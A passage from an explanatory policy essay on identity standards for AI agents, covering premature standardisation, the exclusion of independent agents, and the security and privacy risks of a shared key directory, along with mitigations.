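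Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme called Scaling Trust. It supports research and open tools that would let agents negotiate and check each other's claims even if the people or organisations they act for don't trust one another. Public money makes sense here because a tool that works equally well with every supplier's agents may earn little for any one supplier.

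### Fixing a bad design too early

Network effects make a successful protocol hard to replace, even when it has a serious flaw. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, was designed to let any network claim a route to any other without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally made the site unreachable around the world. Chan and colleagues note that networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol, partly because switching brings little benefit until enough others do the same.

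A voluntary standard can also become hard to avoid. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework for AI risks NIST published in January 2023 appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing rules within 18 months. The article predicts the same for agent standards. If NIST chose a poor identity design now, hospitals could soon have to buy systems that use it.

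Waiting to set standards would narrow the options, because organisations already run agents on shared keys and suppliers are building incompatible systems that customers will find costly to leave. It seems better to standardise a few things that are already well understood, such as how to name an organisation, sign a message and withdraw a key, and to leave tests of agents' behaviour for later. Each protocol should also let two agents agree on which version to use and set dates for retiring old versions. Retiring them can be slow even with strong enforcement. Browser makers dropped two old versions of the web's encryption protocol in about 2020, some 12 years after a better version appeared.

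### Shutting out independent agents

If every website required a recognised ID, a large company's agent could go anywhere, while one built by a student or a patients' charity might be turned away. Otsuka and colleagues list this "two-tiered web" as a risk in the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents. Even if the registration fee is small, a volunteer project may have no legal entity to register. A dominant shop could also cite safety to exclude a rival's agent.

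Supporters of IDs can reply that services already exclude unknown agents, and give them less chance to appeal than an ID system could. A common ID might help a small developer, because one check would replace separate negotiations with 40 distributors. This argument is persuasive only if several issuers compete, the basic ID is free or cheap, and refused applicants are told why and can appeal. Services should also demand IDs only where the risk justifies it. The charity's agent could read public price lists without an ID, and a patient could vouch for the agent when it orders medicine.

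An open standard would let a platform recognise a rival's agent but wouldn't oblige it to, so competition law may be needed to require it. Chan and colleagues mention the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires some large messaging services to work with competing services, but they say it remains to be seen whether similar rules could apply to agents.

### One point of failure, or of surveillance

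A shared directory would be an attractive target for attackers. An intruder who could change its entries might replace the hospital's key with their own and order goods in the hospital's name, and an outage could stop purchases across the country. If every order required a query to the directory, its operator would also learn who buys from whom. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of agents' activity could help attackers find valuable targets and the services those targets use most.

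Signed copies reduce these problems. If the distributor downloads the whole list each night, it can check orders during an outage, and the directory never learns which hospital placed them. A withdrawn key could keep working for a while, as with tokens that nobody checks online. Urgent withdrawals should therefore go to every member at once, in a short list that doesn't depend on who is ordering.

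The hospital can also fetch a fresh signed statement that its key is valid and send it with the order, so the distributor doesn't need to contact the directory. The web has moved away from live checks too. In August 2025 Let's Encrypt shut down a service that let browsers check whether a certificate was still valid, partly because each check could reveal which site a person was visiting.

None of this protects members from an operator that puts false keys in the list. Public logs would let the hospital notice a false key, and requiring signatures from two separate organisations for each change would make false keys harder to add. A government could still compel both organisations to cooperate, so the law needs to limit what governments can demand, and the directory should avoid collecting records of individual orders.
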